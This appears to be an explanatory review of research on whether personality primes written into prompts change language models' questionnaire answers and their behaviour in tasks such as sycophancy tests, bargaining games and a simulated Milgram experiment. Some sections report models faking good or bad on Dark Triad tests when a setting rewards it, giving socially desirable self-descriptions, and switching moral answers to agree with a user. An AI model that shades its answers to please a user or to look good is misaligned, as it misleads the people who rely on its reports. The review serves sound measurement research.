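# Do psychometric personality primes causally change language model behaviour downstream?

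## What is a personality prime, and what would show that it changes behaviour?

A personality prime is text in a language model's prompt that describes the model as having one or more personality traits. The model generates each reply from the text it is given, so an opening line such as "You are an anxious and careful person" can affect everything that follows. Researchers write such lines to make a model stand in for human survey respondents, to give a chatbot a recognisable manner, or to look for unsafe behaviour. They take the traits and the questionnaires that measure them from personality psychology, and usually rely on a questionnaire to confirm that a prime has worked.

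That confirmation covers only how the model describes itself. A separate experiment must test whether the model also makes different choices, such as how to divide money or whether to contradict a user.

### Traits and questionnaires

Most of this research uses the Big Five personality traits: openness (curiosity and imagination), conscientiousness (order and diligence), extraversion (sociability and energy), agreeableness (warmth and cooperation) and neuroticism (proneness to anxiety and low mood). Each trait is a scale on which everyone has a position. Psychologists identified these traits by analysing which adjectives go together when people rate themselves and others. They assumed that a language has words for the important differences between people.

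A common test is the Big Five Inventory, or BFI, which has 44 short statements such as "I see myself as someone who is talkative". The respondent rates each one from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly), a format known as a Likert scale. The score for a trait is the average rating of its statements. Ratings are reversed for statements that describe the opposite of the trait, so a 2 for "is reserved" counts as a 4 towards extraversion.

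Models can take this test in more than one way. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) told the model to reply with a single number. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) took the permitted answer to which the model assigned the highest probability. They also presented each statement alone so that earlier answers could not influence later ones. Both methods produce a self-report score, which is the trait score computed from the model's own answers.

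The Dark Triad is a group of three disagreeable traits that Delroy Paulhus and Kevin Williams grouped together in 2002: Machiavellianism (cynical, planned manipulation), narcissism (grandiosity and a need for admiration) and subclinical psychopathy (callousness and impulsiveness short of a clinical disorder). The traits overlap in practice. The usual quick measure is the Short Dark Triad, which Daniel Jones and Paulhus published in 2014 after cutting a list of 41 statements to 27 (*Psychometric Properties of the Slovak Version of Short Dark Triad*). Nine statements cover each trait, again on a five-point scale. One of the psychopathy items is "Payback needs to be quick and nasty" (*Neural fingerprint of the dark triad*). A prompt that repeated an item like that would come close to instructing the model how to behave.

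### Forms of prime

The simplest primes are lists of adjectives, often with adjustable intensity. Serapio-García and colleagues assembled 104 adjectives that mark the low or high end of a trait, such as "silent" and "talkative", and added qualifiers like "a bit" or "extremely" to set nine levels. An invented example for high agreeableness is: "You are extremely trusting, extremely generous and extremely cooperative." Changing each "extremely" to "a bit" gives a milder version.

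Other primes are worded like questionnaire items: "You strongly agree that you forgive people quickly. You strongly disagree that winning an argument matters to you." This form has a weakness when the researcher checks it with a similar questionnaire, because the model can get the intended score by matching the questionnaire's sentences to those in the prime.

A character sketch describes a person and leaves the model to infer the trait: "Ines, 58, runs a village pharmacy, knows every customer by name and lets the regulars pay late." Sketches are closer to the personas people write for real products, but they also specify an age, a job and a setting. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) used 30 such descriptions, chosen to differ in demographics, occupation and personality.

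The wording around the traits also varies. Han and colleagues placed the same keywords in three frames from earlier research. One began "You are a character who is", and another asked for answers matching a description. The third, which is partly an order to obey, told the model to adopt an identity and stay "in strict accordance" with it.

Every prime also needs a comparison condition. Han and colleagues used an empty system prompt, "You are a helpful assistant" and "Respond to instructions" as their neutral conditions. Some experiments instead compare a high-trait prime with a low-trait one, which gives a bigger contrast but cannot show which prime caused the difference in behaviour.

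### Three claims and one formula

S stands for the self-report score and B for behaviour on some task, such as the share of a sum of money that the model gives away. Three claims about S and B are easy to confuse.

The prime may change the model's questionnaire score (S). An experiment that tests this is called a manipulation check, because it shows whether the prime changed what its writer meant to change. The prime may also change the model's behaviour (B). Separately, S may predict B, which psychologists call predictive validity. This can hold or fail without any prime, and testing it requires measuring B with something other than a questionnaire. Serapio-García and colleagues correlated agreeableness scores with scores on an aggression questionnaire, which tests only whether a model's self-descriptions agree with one another.

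The effect of a prime on behaviour is

E[B | do(prime)] − E[B | do(neutral prompt)]

where E is the average over many runs, and do(), a notation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means that the experimenter set the prompt and did not merely find it there. With chat logs from real users the distinction matters a good deal. People who write "you are a ruthless negotiator" probably also bring ruthless negotiations, so comparing their chats with everybody else's would mix up the prompt with the task. If the experimenter assigns prompts at random, or runs every task under both prompts, the tasks are the same on both sides apart from chance. Whatever difference remains in B is the effect of the text.

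A prime can change behaviour without acting through the trait it names. For example, "You are selfish, cold and uncooperative" describes low agreeableness, but it also expresses disapproval, tells the model to play a part, and contains a word, "uncooperative", that nearly names a move in a bargaining game. Random assignment identifies only the combined effect of these features, and a successful manipulation check does not separate them either. If the questionnaire score (S) and behaviour in the game (B) both fall, one underlying change may have lowered both. Or the words may have affected each separately, S because the questionnaire items resemble the prime and B because "uncooperative" suggests refusing a deal. Distinguishing these explanations requires experiments that vary the wording while holding the trait fixed, or vary the trait while holding the wording fixed.

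A prime may also change behaviour by making the model worse at the task. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *More Than Just Style*, point out that every output reflects ability, instructions and behavioural preference together, so they ran ability tests alongside their personality questionnaire. They used the thinking–feeling scale of the Myers-Briggs typology, not the Big Five. A prompt that stressed empathy and personal values lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, by 5.65 percentage points on a test of school science. In a gambling task, a similar loss of ability could be mistaken for recklessness.

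### The tasks that stand for behaviour

A behavioural task is a test scored on what the model chooses or does. Five recur in this literature, and Han and colleagues adapted the first four below from human psychology.

The Columbia Card Task measures risk-taking. The model is told that 32 cards lie face down, how many of them win or lose points, and that a losing card ends the game. It then states how many cards it would turn over. This corresponds to the "cold" version for people, described by Markiewicz, Kubińska and Tyszka (2015) in *Confounding dynamic risk taking propensity with a momentum prognostic strategy*. In the "hot" version, players turn the cards over one by one, and Markiewicz and colleagues found that beliefs about winning streaks then affect the result.

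Even the cold version measures arithmetic as well as temperament. Suppose 31 cards win 30 points each and one loses 250. With n cards left, turning another gains points on average as long as 30(n − 1) > 250, which holds down to n = 10, so a player who cares only about expected points turns 23 cards. A model that answers 23 may simply have calculated well. The prompt that Han and colleagues used also states that the goal is to maximise total points, which leaves less room for a cautious or daring character to affect the answer than the label "risk-taking" suggests.

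The sycophancy test is based on Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, in which people went along with a group's wrong answers about the length of a line. The model first answers yes or no to a moral dilemma with no objectively correct answer. A user then presents the same dilemma and argues for the opposite answer. The score is the share of dilemmas on which the model changes its answer.

The honesty test measures confidence calibration. The model answers a factual question in one word and rates its confidence from 0 to 10, then sees the answer in a second prompt and rates its confidence again. Confidence that exceeds accuracy counts as overconfidence, and a difference between the two ratings counts as inconsistency. Half the questions contain made-up entities, which a well-calibrated model should be unsure about. Calibration is a loose measure of honesty, since a model can be badly calibrated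 without deceiving anybody.

In the word-association test, the model assigns words such as "peace", "violence", "gentle" and "hostile" to one of two social groups, for example Black or White. The score runs from −1 to 1, and zero means no preference.

In the ultimatum game, which comes from economics, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. A proposer who makes a low offer therefore risks losing everything, and a player who rejects one gives up money to punish the proposer. In the simpler dictator game, the second player can't reject the split, so the first has no strategic reason to offer a decent share.

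### Two invented results

Suppose an agreeableness prime raises a model's self-report score from 3.2 to 4.8 on the five-point scale. In the sycophancy test, the model switches its answer on 410 of 1,000 dilemmas under the neutral prompt and on 420 under the prime. The prime clearly passes the manipulation check, but its estimated effect on behaviour is one percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval from about −3 to +5. With only 100 dilemmas, the interval would have been about −13 to +15, and "no significant effect" would have been weak evidence that the prime doesn't change behaviour.

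In one example, four models each play the ultimatum game with 100 coins, first under a neutral prompt and then under a prime that describes them as selfish and uncooperative.

| Model | Agreeableness score, unprimed | Coins offered, unprimed | Coins offered, primed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 40 | 20 |
| B | 3.5 | 45 | 25 |
| C | 4.0 | 45 | 25 |
| D | 4.5 | 40 | 20 |

The prime lowers every offer by 20 coins, a large causal effect. Yet unprimed questionnaire scores don't help predict unprimed offers. The correlation between them is exactly zero, meaning they have no linear relation. This can happen if the prime pushes models well outside the range in which they ordinarily differ, or if its words bear directly on the offer.

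Pooling the primed and unprimed runs would hide this. If the prime also lowers all four agreeableness scores to 1.5, the correlation between score and offer across all eight rows is about 0.92. Nearly all of that correlation comes from the prime changing both the score and the offer. So a high correlation in data that includes primed runs is poor evidence that a questionnaire can predict how an unprimed model will act.

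### Effect sizes, and what to expect from people

Experiments with primes often report Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual results spread around their average. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. These thresholds come from studies of people, where the standard deviation measures how much individuals differ from one another.

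A very large d (the shift in a score divided by its standard deviation) may mean only that a model gives nearly the same answers on every run. Han and colleagues collected 27 outputs per condition for each model, using three system prompts, three temperature settings (temperature controls how random the model's word choice is) and three repeats. This is nearer to one person filling in a form 27 times than to 27 people filling it in once, and at low temperatures the answers can be almost identical. If a prime shifts a score by 0.2 points and the runs have a standard deviation of 0.02, d is 10. In *Politeness and Compassion Differentially Predict Adherence to Fairness Norms*, Zhao, Ferguson and Smillie (2017) found a standard deviation of 0.59 for agreeableness among 340 people. With that standard deviation, the same shift gives a d of 0.34.

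Running one model more times also makes the estimate for that model more precise, but it isn't evidence that another model would respond the same way. Researchers can account for this in their statistics. Han and colleagues fitted statistical models with separate baselines for groups of runs that shared a setting. Kocielnik and colleagues computed correlations within each language model and checked their results by resampling whole language models.

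Personality questionnaires predict people's behaviour modestly, and that is the natural standard for judging the link between score and behaviour in language models. Kocielnik and colleagues say the correlation between a broad trait and a specific behaviour is rarely more than about 0.20, which is slightly low. Funder (2009), in *Persons, behaviors and situations*, quotes Walter Mischel's 1968 figure of 0.20 to 0.30 for the correlation between a questionnaire trait and almost any outcome not itself measured by questionnaire, and adds that a later estimate raised the upper limit to 0.40. With a correlation of 0.30 to 0.40, predictions between two outcomes are right 65–70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

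Correlations between self-reported traits and behaviour tend to be low in individual results. Zhao and colleagues found a correlation of 0.17 between agreeableness and the amount people gave away in the dictator game. A meta-analysis cited in *Dispositional cognitive effort investment and behavioral demand avoidance* found a correlation of only 0.10 between self-reported self-control and laboratory tests of executive function (planning, attention and restraint).

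Part of the reason is that the tasks are noisy. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, estimated the reliability of behavioural risk tasks at 0.25, against 0.61 for questions about willingness to take risks, where 1 would mean no random error. Noise limits the observable correlation to the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, here about 0.39, even if the underlying attitude and behaviour matched perfectly. Another reason is that traits are broader than the behaviours they are used to predict. Funder observes that prediction improves as the trait becomes as specific as the behaviour, but that a narrower trait explains less.

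These figures also give a rough estimate of how much a prime should change behaviour if it worked as the trait does in people. The invented prime above raised agreeableness by 1.6 points, or 2.7 of the standard deviations that Zhao and colleagues measured. Multiplying 2.7 by their correlation of 0.17 gives a predicted rise in dictator-game giving of a little under half a standard deviation, or about one point out of ten. This estimate assumes that the human correlation is causal and stays linear over a shift this large, and neither is certain. Still, a prime that raised giving by five points would be doing something other than imitating an ordinary human trait, and its wording would be the first explanation to check.

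## Do primes change a model's questionnaire answers?

Personality primes easily change questionnaire answers. In large models trained to follow instructions, a list of adjectives can move a trait score from near the bottom of the scale to near the top. This change is hard to interpret because the model may only be giving answers that match the prime.

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Inducing Personality in Pre-trained Language Models*, gave an early demonstration that primes change questionnaire answers, using GPT-3.5. They expanded a bare statement of the trait into a list of trait words, then had the model turn the list into a short portrait, which became the prime. The portrait for agreeableness raised the model's agreeableness score from 3.58 to 5.00, the maximum. It also raised conscientiousness from 3.83 to 4.75 and lowered neuroticism from 3.12 to 1.71, so the answers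 moved towards those of a generally admirable person, not just an agreeable one.

### Testing the questionnaire, then shifting the scores

The most thorough study is Serapio-García and colleagues' *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025). They checked whether the questionnaires worked on language models before trying to shift any scores.

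The researchers gave 18 models the IPIP-NEO, a Big Five questionnaire with 300 statements, along with the much shorter BFI and 11 questionnaires on related subjects such as mood, aggression and values. Checks of this kind rely on correlations, so they need answers that vary, but a model that always gives its most probable answer produces only one set. To create variation, the researchers put a short biography before each statement, such as one of somebody who likes mushroom ravioli and works in an animal shelter. They combined 50 biographies with five ways of introducing the statement and five ways of presenting the rating scale, making 1,250 versions of each questionnaire.

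A questionnaire is reliable if a respondent answers statements about the same trait consistently. This is usually measured with Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 when answers to those statements rise and fall together. Validity needs more evidence, so the researchers required agreeableness scores on the IPIP-NEO to correlate strongly with agreeableness scores on the BFI, and much less with the other four BFI traits. They also compared the correlations between IPIP-NEO scores and the related questionnaires to those found in people.

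Base models, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions, did not score consistently across the two questionnaires. The average correlation between matching traits was 0.00 for the base version of Llama 2 70B. It was 0.82 for the chat version and 0.90 for both GPT-4o and Google's Flan-PaLM 540B.

The researchers then tried to shift the scores of 12 instruction-tuned models with their 104 adjectives. They wrote one prompt for every combination of five traits, nine levels and the fifty biographies, which made 2,250 prompts. Each model rated all 300 statements under every prompt, giving 675,000 answers per model. In 11 of the 12 models, the average rank correlation between the prompted level and the resulting score was at least 0.80.

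The size of the shift depended on the model. The median scores at the lowest and highest levels differed by an average of 3.67 points for Flan-PaLM 540B but only 0.78 for Mistral 7B Instruct, out of a possible 4 on the five-point scale. Primes also had less effect when a prompt set all five traits to extremes at once. Flan-PaLM 8B's agreeableness score then moved only from 2.88 to 3.52, although GPT-4o and Flan-PaLM 540B still averaged shifts of at least 2.5 points.

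### What the social media posts add

Questionnaires that agree with one another might share the same faults, so Serapio-García and colleagues had four of the models write social media status updates under the same 2,250 primes. They rated the updates with software that estimates an author's personality from text. Prompted and rated trait levels correlated at 0.68 to 0.82, depending on the model. Flan-PaLM 540B often used words such as "hate", "depressed" and "nervous" when primed for extreme neuroticism, and "happy", "relaxing" and "wonderful" when primed for the opposite.

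This is a real effect on open-ended output, but it is mostly evidence about style. Writing a status update doesn't require a model to divide money or contradict a user, and a model can sound anxious in one without becoming more cautious in a gamble. The essays that Jiang and colleagues collected have a similar limit, because GPT-3.5 only described what it would feel and do in imagined situations, such as waiting at a party for a late friend. Human readers then judged whether the prime had moved the answer in the intended direction. They said it had in 92% of judgements for low extraversion but only 45% for low conscientiousness, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

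Questionnaire scores also correlated at 0.67 with the personality rated in the status updates, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people. The comparison favours the models because each pair of scores came from the same prime, and the primes ranged from one extreme of a trait to the other. As in the earlier ultimatum-game example, such a correlation is weak evidence of what an unprimed score can predict.

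### Scores that move on request

Psychologists call it faking good when people exaggerate their virtues on a personality test, perhaps to get a job, and faking bad when they exaggerate their problems, perhaps to get a lighter sentence. Popa, Cola and colleagues (2026), in *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs*, looked for both in seven models, including GPT-4.1, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek-V3.2. They measured the Dark Triad with TRAIT, a test that describes about 1,000 situations per trait and offers four responses to each, two of them typical of a high scorer. This makes TRAIT more like a situational judgement test, in which the respondent picks a course of action, than a list of self-descriptions.

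The main experiment described settings in which one kind of answer would be advantageous, without telling the models to fake. To elicit faking good, the prompts cast the model as a candidate for work at a psychological treatment centre, or as a prisoner whose assessment would affect reintegration into society. To elicit faking bad, they cast it as an applicant to lead a restructuring that would hurt employees, or as someone undergoing an assessment in which signs of impairment could lead to treatment instead of punishment. The baseline prompt stated that the answers were private and that nobody would judge them.

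Machiavellianism and narcissism scores fell in most models in the fake-good settings, particularly the job setting. The fake-bad job setting raised both scores in most models, while the fake-bad legal setting gave mixed results. Psychopathy scores changed less consistently, partly because several models already scored near zero and could not fall much further.

In a follow-up, the job prompt explicitly told the model to "project a ruthless strategic profile", and the legal prompt told it to simulate severe impairment. The job prompt raised Machiavellianism and narcissism scores by more than 70 percentage points in most models. The legal prompt had a smaller effect. Between 37% and 61% of GPT-4.1's questions went unanswered or were filtered, mainly in the legal setting. The models were evidently able to produce high scores despite scoring low at baseline.

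When people fake their answers, they depart from an honest answer, but it is less clear what a model's honest answer would be. The assurance of privacy in the baseline prompt may itself affect the answers. A personality prime and a request to fake are both text that makes some answers more appropriate than others, and we can't tell from a questionnaire score whether the model's behaviour has changed broadly or the model is complying only on the questionnaire.

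The two kinds of text can also act together. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) gave nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, fifty personas with known Big Five profiles. The models answered as each persona twice, once when told to be honest and once when told to make the best possible impression. On ordinary rating scales, the second instruction shifted all five traits towards the desirable end in all nine models, and all 45 shifts were significant.

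The researchers then paired the same statements so that the two in each pair were about equally desirable, and asked which one described the persona better. Only 4 of the 45 shifts remained significant. The scores still correlated with the intended profiles at 0.50 or more for most models, so the personas had a more specific effect than making the answers more desirable. Such a correlation is better evidence that a prime has worked than a rise on a standard scale.

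### Desirable answers and yes-saying

Models tend to give answers that make them look good, even when nobody asks them to. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, varied how many of 100 Big Five statements a model saw at once. When GPT-4 saw 20 statements at once instead of one, its neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02 and its other four scores rose. The average shift was 1.20 human standard deviations. Given only five statements, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified the source as a personality survey more than 90% of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking a personality survey had about the same effect as showing it five statements.

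Before any prime is applied, a model's score is often already close to the end of the scale. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* reports an unprimed conscientiousness score of 4.69 for GPT-5, against a human average of 3.55. A prime for high conscientiousness can raise that score by at most 0.31 points, while a prime for low conscientiousness can lower it by up to 3.69. A small rise under the first prime would therefore be little evidence of how strong the prime was. Showing the statements one at a time rather than all together can also, by itself, move the baseline by more than a human standard deviation.

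Another distortion is a tendency to agree with whatever the statement says. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, found that models often agreed both that they were extraverted and that they were introverted. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, separated this bias from the trait with a simple model of each answer:

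answer = 3 + k(θ − 3) + b + noise

Here 3 is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the respondent's level of the trait, and b is the bias towards one end of the scale. The sign k is +1 for an ordinary statement and −1 for a reversed one. A higher θ raises answers to ordinary statements and lowers answers to reversed ones, while a higher b raises both. If F is the average raw answer to the ordinary statements and R is the average to the reversed ones, then 3 + (F − R)/2 estimates θ and (F + R)/2 − 3 estimates b.

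Suppose a prime raises F from 3.6 to 4.6 and R from 2.8 to 3.4. A questionnaire without reversed statements would show the trait rising by one point. By the formula, the trait rises only from 3.4 to 3.6, and the bias rises from 0.2 to 1.0.

Meyer and colleagues attributed 81–90% of the differences among 56 unprimed models to this bias, compared with 9–16% of the differences among people. This is strong evidence against ranking models by their default personality scores.

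A general tendency to agree or disagree with statements doesn't explain the large effects of primes. Between 40% and 60% of the IPIP-NEO's statements for each trait are reversed, so a model that switched from rating everything 1 to rating everything 5 would change its trait score by at most 0.8 points. Flan-PaLM 540B's scores shifted by 3.67 points on average, which is possible only if the model answered ordinary and reversed statements in opposite ways, as somebody who had understood the prime would.

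### Structure and stability

People's answers about sociability and assertiveness tend to vary together, and fairly independently of their answers about tidiness. Factor analysis is a statistical method that looks for such groups. Sühr and colleagues applied it and a related method to answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 under 100 personas, and did not find the five clean groups that human answers produce.

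They also showed that a high alpha can mislead. Llama 2 reached an average alpha of 0.94 when it was given its earlier answers, but a statistical model with one underlying factor per trait fitted its answers very badly. On a common index of fit, where 0.95 is the usual threshold, this statistical model scored 0.49 for Llama 2, 0.78 for GPT-4 and 0.79 for humans. When the statistical model divided each trait into three parts, the score rose to 0.90 for humans but fell to 0.55 for GPT-4.

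The personas in this experiment were short biographies with details such as a love of hiking, and did not name Big Five traits. The result therefore shows that a model doesn't reproduce the human pattern when its answers vary with such details. A prime that names a trait could still move that trait's score. But the result weakens the inference from that score to anything else, because we can infer a broad range of habits from a person's score only to the extent that those habits go together.

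Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, tested whether scores stay the same under changes that should not affect them. They put the statements of the BFI and the Short Dark Triad in 250 different orders and reworded each statement in 100 ways. Larger models answered more consistently, but even those above 400 billion parameters had a typical standard deviation of more than 0.3 points per statement. Letting the models reason before answering generally made their answers more variable. Keeping earlier questions and answers in the conversation increased variability in models below 50 billion parameters and reduced it in the four larger ones.

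Variation of this size is a serious problem when comparing two models whose scores differ by 0.2, but it matters much less when a prime moves a score by three points. Averaging across statements also reduces the variation. If the errors on nine statements were independent, a standard deviation of 0.3 per statement would shrink to 0.1 for the trait. However, a change in question order may push several answers in the same direction, in which case averaging would help less.

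According to the study's abstract, "misaligned" personas (the antisocial and schizophrenia profiles) gave more variable answers than a plain assistant, but in the detailed results the increase was significant only for the schizophrenia profile. Tosato and colleagues suggest that inconsistency might be a marker of misalignment, but one clinical profile is weak evidence for that.

### Does size solve the problem?

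Defenders of the questionnaires can reply that many of the failures come from small or old models. Serapio-García and colleagues found that reliability and validity improved with instruction tuning and, among instruction-tuned models, generally with size. Flan-PaLM 62B had average reliabilities in the mid to high 0.90s, while its base model's alphas ranged from −0.55 to 0.67. A small model that can't follow the prime or understand a reversed statement will produce poor data on any questionnaire.

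The improvement is only partial. Meyer and colleagues found less bias in proprietary models than in open ones, but among the open models the decline with size was weak and statistically insignificant. They also found that a questionnaire's apparent reliability depended almost entirely on its share of reversed statements, with a correlation of −0.95 across 29 questionnaires and tasks. Alpha ranged from 0.85 to 0.96 where nearly all statements pointed the same way, but the consistency vanished where reversed and unreversed statements were balanced. Salecha and colleagues found that another problem, the pull towards desirable answers, was strongest in larger and newer models.

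These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Serapio-García and colleagues measured how one model's answers vary across prompts, while Meyer and colleagues measured how default answers vary across models. A questionnaire can detect the personality that a capable model has been prompted to adopt and still be nearly useless for telling two unprompted models apart.

### When the prime restates the questionnaire

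A questionnaire is weakest as a manipulation check when the prime has nearly the same content. Serapio-García and colleagues matched their adjectives to the 30 narrower traits, or facets, that the IPIP-NEO measures, and a psychometrician wrote extra adjectives where a facet had too few. The resulting prime is thorough, but it therefore covers every topic in the questionnaire. For example, the adjectives include "cooperative", and the study's statements include "I value cooperation over competition".

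A program much simpler than a language model could pass the same check by using a thesaurus to compare each statement with the prime, then answering 5 if the meanings match and 1 if they are opposed. Primes for high and low agreeableness would move its score across almost the whole scale. But the program can't play the ultimatum game or talk to a user, so the prime can't have changed any other behaviour.

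*MindShift* (2025) is an example of how easily the check becomes circular. It gave the MMPI, a clinical personality questionnaire, to Qwen-2 and Llama 3 models, with prompts meant to raise or lower their score on a scale. In the large instruction-tuned models, the score moved in the expected direction in 95–100% of cases. The paper took this as evidence that the MMPI measures personality traits in language models, but the thesaurus program would have produced the same result.

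The check is still useful because if a prime doesn't change the score, the model may have ignored or misread it, and a null result on a later task would be hard to interpret. The check would be more demanding if the questionnaire covered something the prime left out. For instance, an experimenter could describe the model only as altruistic, then score its answers to the statements about cooperation, a different facet of agreeableness. A rise in that score would show that the model had generalised from one facet to another, though only in how it describes itself.

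## Do Big Five primes change a model's choices?

Big Five primes can change what a model chooses, and in some games they change it completely. The size of the effect varies widely with the task and the wording, and its direction often differs from what the trait predicts in people. The best-known experiment found almost no change in behaviour.

### Sycophancy and card-turning

Psychologists have found that agreeable people tend to be more sycophantic, and that people with more self-regulation (control over their impulses and goals) tend to take fewer risks. Self-regulation is not one of the Big Five, but it is closely related to conscientiousness. Han and colleagues tested both links by priming 12 instruction-tuned models, including Qwen2.5 1.5B, Llama 3.1 405B, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The agreeableness primes used words such as "supportive" and "compassionate", and the self-regulation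 primes used words such as "disciplined" and "goal-oriented". They put three keyword lists for each trait into the sentence frames described earlier and compared the results with those from their neutral prompts.

The primes shifted self-reports as intended, with target-trait coefficients of about 3.6 to 4.4 for agreeableness and 2.2 to 2.9 for self-regulation, all statistically significant. For sycophancy, the coefficients ranged from −0.05 to 0.32 across the three frames. At least one was highly significant and at least one was not. For risk-taking in the card task, they ranged from −0.14 to 0.20, and none was significant.

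These coefficients need some care, because the regressions run in the opposite direction to the causal question. They predict from a model's behaviour whether it had received the prime:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + βz + controls

Here p is the probability that a run used the prime, z is the sycophancy score in standard deviations, and the controls are the model, temperature and prompt variant. If half the runs used the prime, a run one standard deviation above average in sycophancy has about a 58% chance of being primed with a β of 0.32. With a β of 4, the chance would be 98%.

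Because the experimenters assigned the primes, a slope that differs reliably from zero is still evidence that the prime affected behaviour. β is close to Cohen's d when the slope is small and the scores are roughly normal, so 0.32 corresponds to a small effect, and at least one of the wordings did change sycophancy.

A slope near zero is harder to interpret. If a prime made six models more sycophantic and the other six less sycophantic by the same amount, the pooled slope would be about zero even though every model had changed. The controls account for differences in the models' baselines, but not for differences in how they respond to the prime.

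The contrast between 4 and 0.32 also doesn't show how much more self-reports moved than behaviour. As with Cohen's d, a modest shift can produce a huge slope if a model gives nearly the same answer on every run. The self-report regressions included six trait scores at once, so each coefficient compares runs with equal scores on the other five traits. Han and colleagues report that the self-regulation prime reduced agreeableness, for example, because the coefficient for agreeableness was −1.1 to −1.8. But that coefficient can be negative even if average agreeableness stayed the same.

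Han and colleagues also tested only high levels of each trait, which leaves little room for change in models whose self-reports already indicate agreeableness. The expected effects of the primes are unclear too. A compassionate adviser has no obvious reason to reverse a moral judgement because a user disagrees, and a disciplined player who wants the most points might turn over more cards or fewer.

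The version of the paper presented in 2026 at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, keeps the original conclusion. In its abstract, Han and colleagues write that persona injection has "little or inconsistent effect on actual behavior". That describes their results fairly, as long as readers don't take "little" to mean "none".

### Decisions that move part of the way

*ActTraitBench* (Yang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) used both high and low primes and tried to match each task more closely to a trait. The researchers wrote 11 short scenarios, each meant to bring out one facet of a Big Five trait, and kept only those in which people's decisions correlated with their questionnaire scores. The correlations ranged from 0.21 to 0.54 in samples of 47 or 94 people. In each scenario, the model gives a number from 0 to 99, such as how many points to allocate or how much extra to pay, and explains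 its choice in about 50 words. GPT-5.4 rated the number and explanation together on a five-point scale, and the researchers adjusted the ratings to fit the human distribution.

Fourteen models were primed to score 4 (high) or 2 (low) on each Big Five trait, and their self-reports and decisions were then compared with those targets. In 12 of the 14 models, decisions missed the target by more than self-reports did. DeepSeek V4 Pro's self-reports were off by 0.12 points on average and its decisions by 0.55. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 0.31 and 0.54.

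Every model's decisions still shifted with the primes. If the primes had no effect on a model, its decision score would be the same under both. That score's distances from the targets of 2 and 4 would add up to at least 2, so the average miss would be at least 1. The models' average misses were between 0.32 and 0.92. By the same arithmetic, DeepSeek V4 Pro's decision scores under the high and low primes must have differed by at least 0.91 points on average, nearly half the intended gap.

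Some of that movement may reflect differences in style, because the rating covered the model's explanation as well as the number of points it allocated. A model could allocate the same number under both primes but justify the choice more anxiously under one.

Yang and colleagues also tried adding a step before the decision, in which the model listed its traits, identified which of them the situation involved and planned an action consistent with them. The gap between self-reports and decisions shrank in 12 of 13 models, and by 21% on average. In a comparison on seven models, simply reminding the model of its persona produced about four-fifths as much improvement as the full step. Part of the gap therefore probably arises because models don't apply the prime to a decision unless the task brings it up. However, asking a model to act consistently with a persona also instructs it to comply, so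 the improvement is weak evidence that the prime had produced anything like a trait.

### Bargaining and obedience

Zakazov, Boronski and colleagues found much larger effects in *Assessing Social Alignment* (2024), although they present their results as a failure of personality prompting. They used the nine-level adjective primes of Serapio-García and colleagues, and every model's self-reports on a 300-item questionnaire followed the primes.

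In their ultimatum game, the model was the responder and had to accept or reject a share of $10. The researchers varied agreeableness and openness in seven models, with 50 runs for each combination of trait level and offer. For a human comparison, they used a 2007 dissertation by Mehta, which found that people who score higher on either trait are more likely to accept unfair offers. Priming the models for higher agreeableness also made them more likely to accept unfair offers, but priming for higher openness made all seven more likely to reject an offer.

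The researchers also asked whether a stronger prime produces a stronger effect. They fitted this equation to the decisions:

acceptance = c + Θ(level) + Θ(offer) × offer

Each of the nine trait levels has its own Θ(level), so the equation doesn't assume that the effect rises smoothly. The nine values changed steadily in one direction only for GPT-4. In the other models, more intense adjectives sometimes moved acceptance the wrong way. So even where a prime pushed choices in the expected direction overall, its intensity didn't reliably predict the size of the effect.

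The second experiment was a text version of Stanley Milgram's obedience study, in which an experimenter orders a "teacher" to give a "learner" increasingly strong electric shocks. The model wrote what the teacher did at each stage, and a judge model checked whether the teacher had stopped or hesitated. The prime described the teacher rather than the model, so the experiment tested how the model writes a character. The table shows the average shock level at which the teacher withdrew.

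| Model | No prime | Least agreeable | Most agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.4 | 33.9 | 5.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 33.4 | 35.4 | 24.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24.6 | 27.1 | 15.4 |

GPT-4o's most agreeable teachers all withdrew before the 315-volt level, where the learner starts pounding on the wall. The pattern held with a rewritten introduction, with averages of 35.3 and 7.1. Conscientiousness primes produced no significant change from the baseline in any of the three models, though Llama's highly conscientious teacher continued about six levels longer than its unconscientious one.

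An earlier study by Bègue and colleagues found that more agreeable and more conscientious people gave stronger shocks. Zakazov and colleagues therefore count the agreeableness result as a failure, since the models moved the other way. That is reasonable if the goal is to use primed models in place of human participants. But the drop of 28 levels is still among the clearest evidence available that a prime can change behaviour.

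The reversal may occur because agreeableness covers both going along with others and caring about them, and a participant in Milgram's experiment can't do both. The human correlation suggests that going along matters more in people. In the models, the prime seems to have made the teacher kinder. Zakazov and colleagues similarly describe agreeableness as a proxy for how "good" or "evil" the teacher was.

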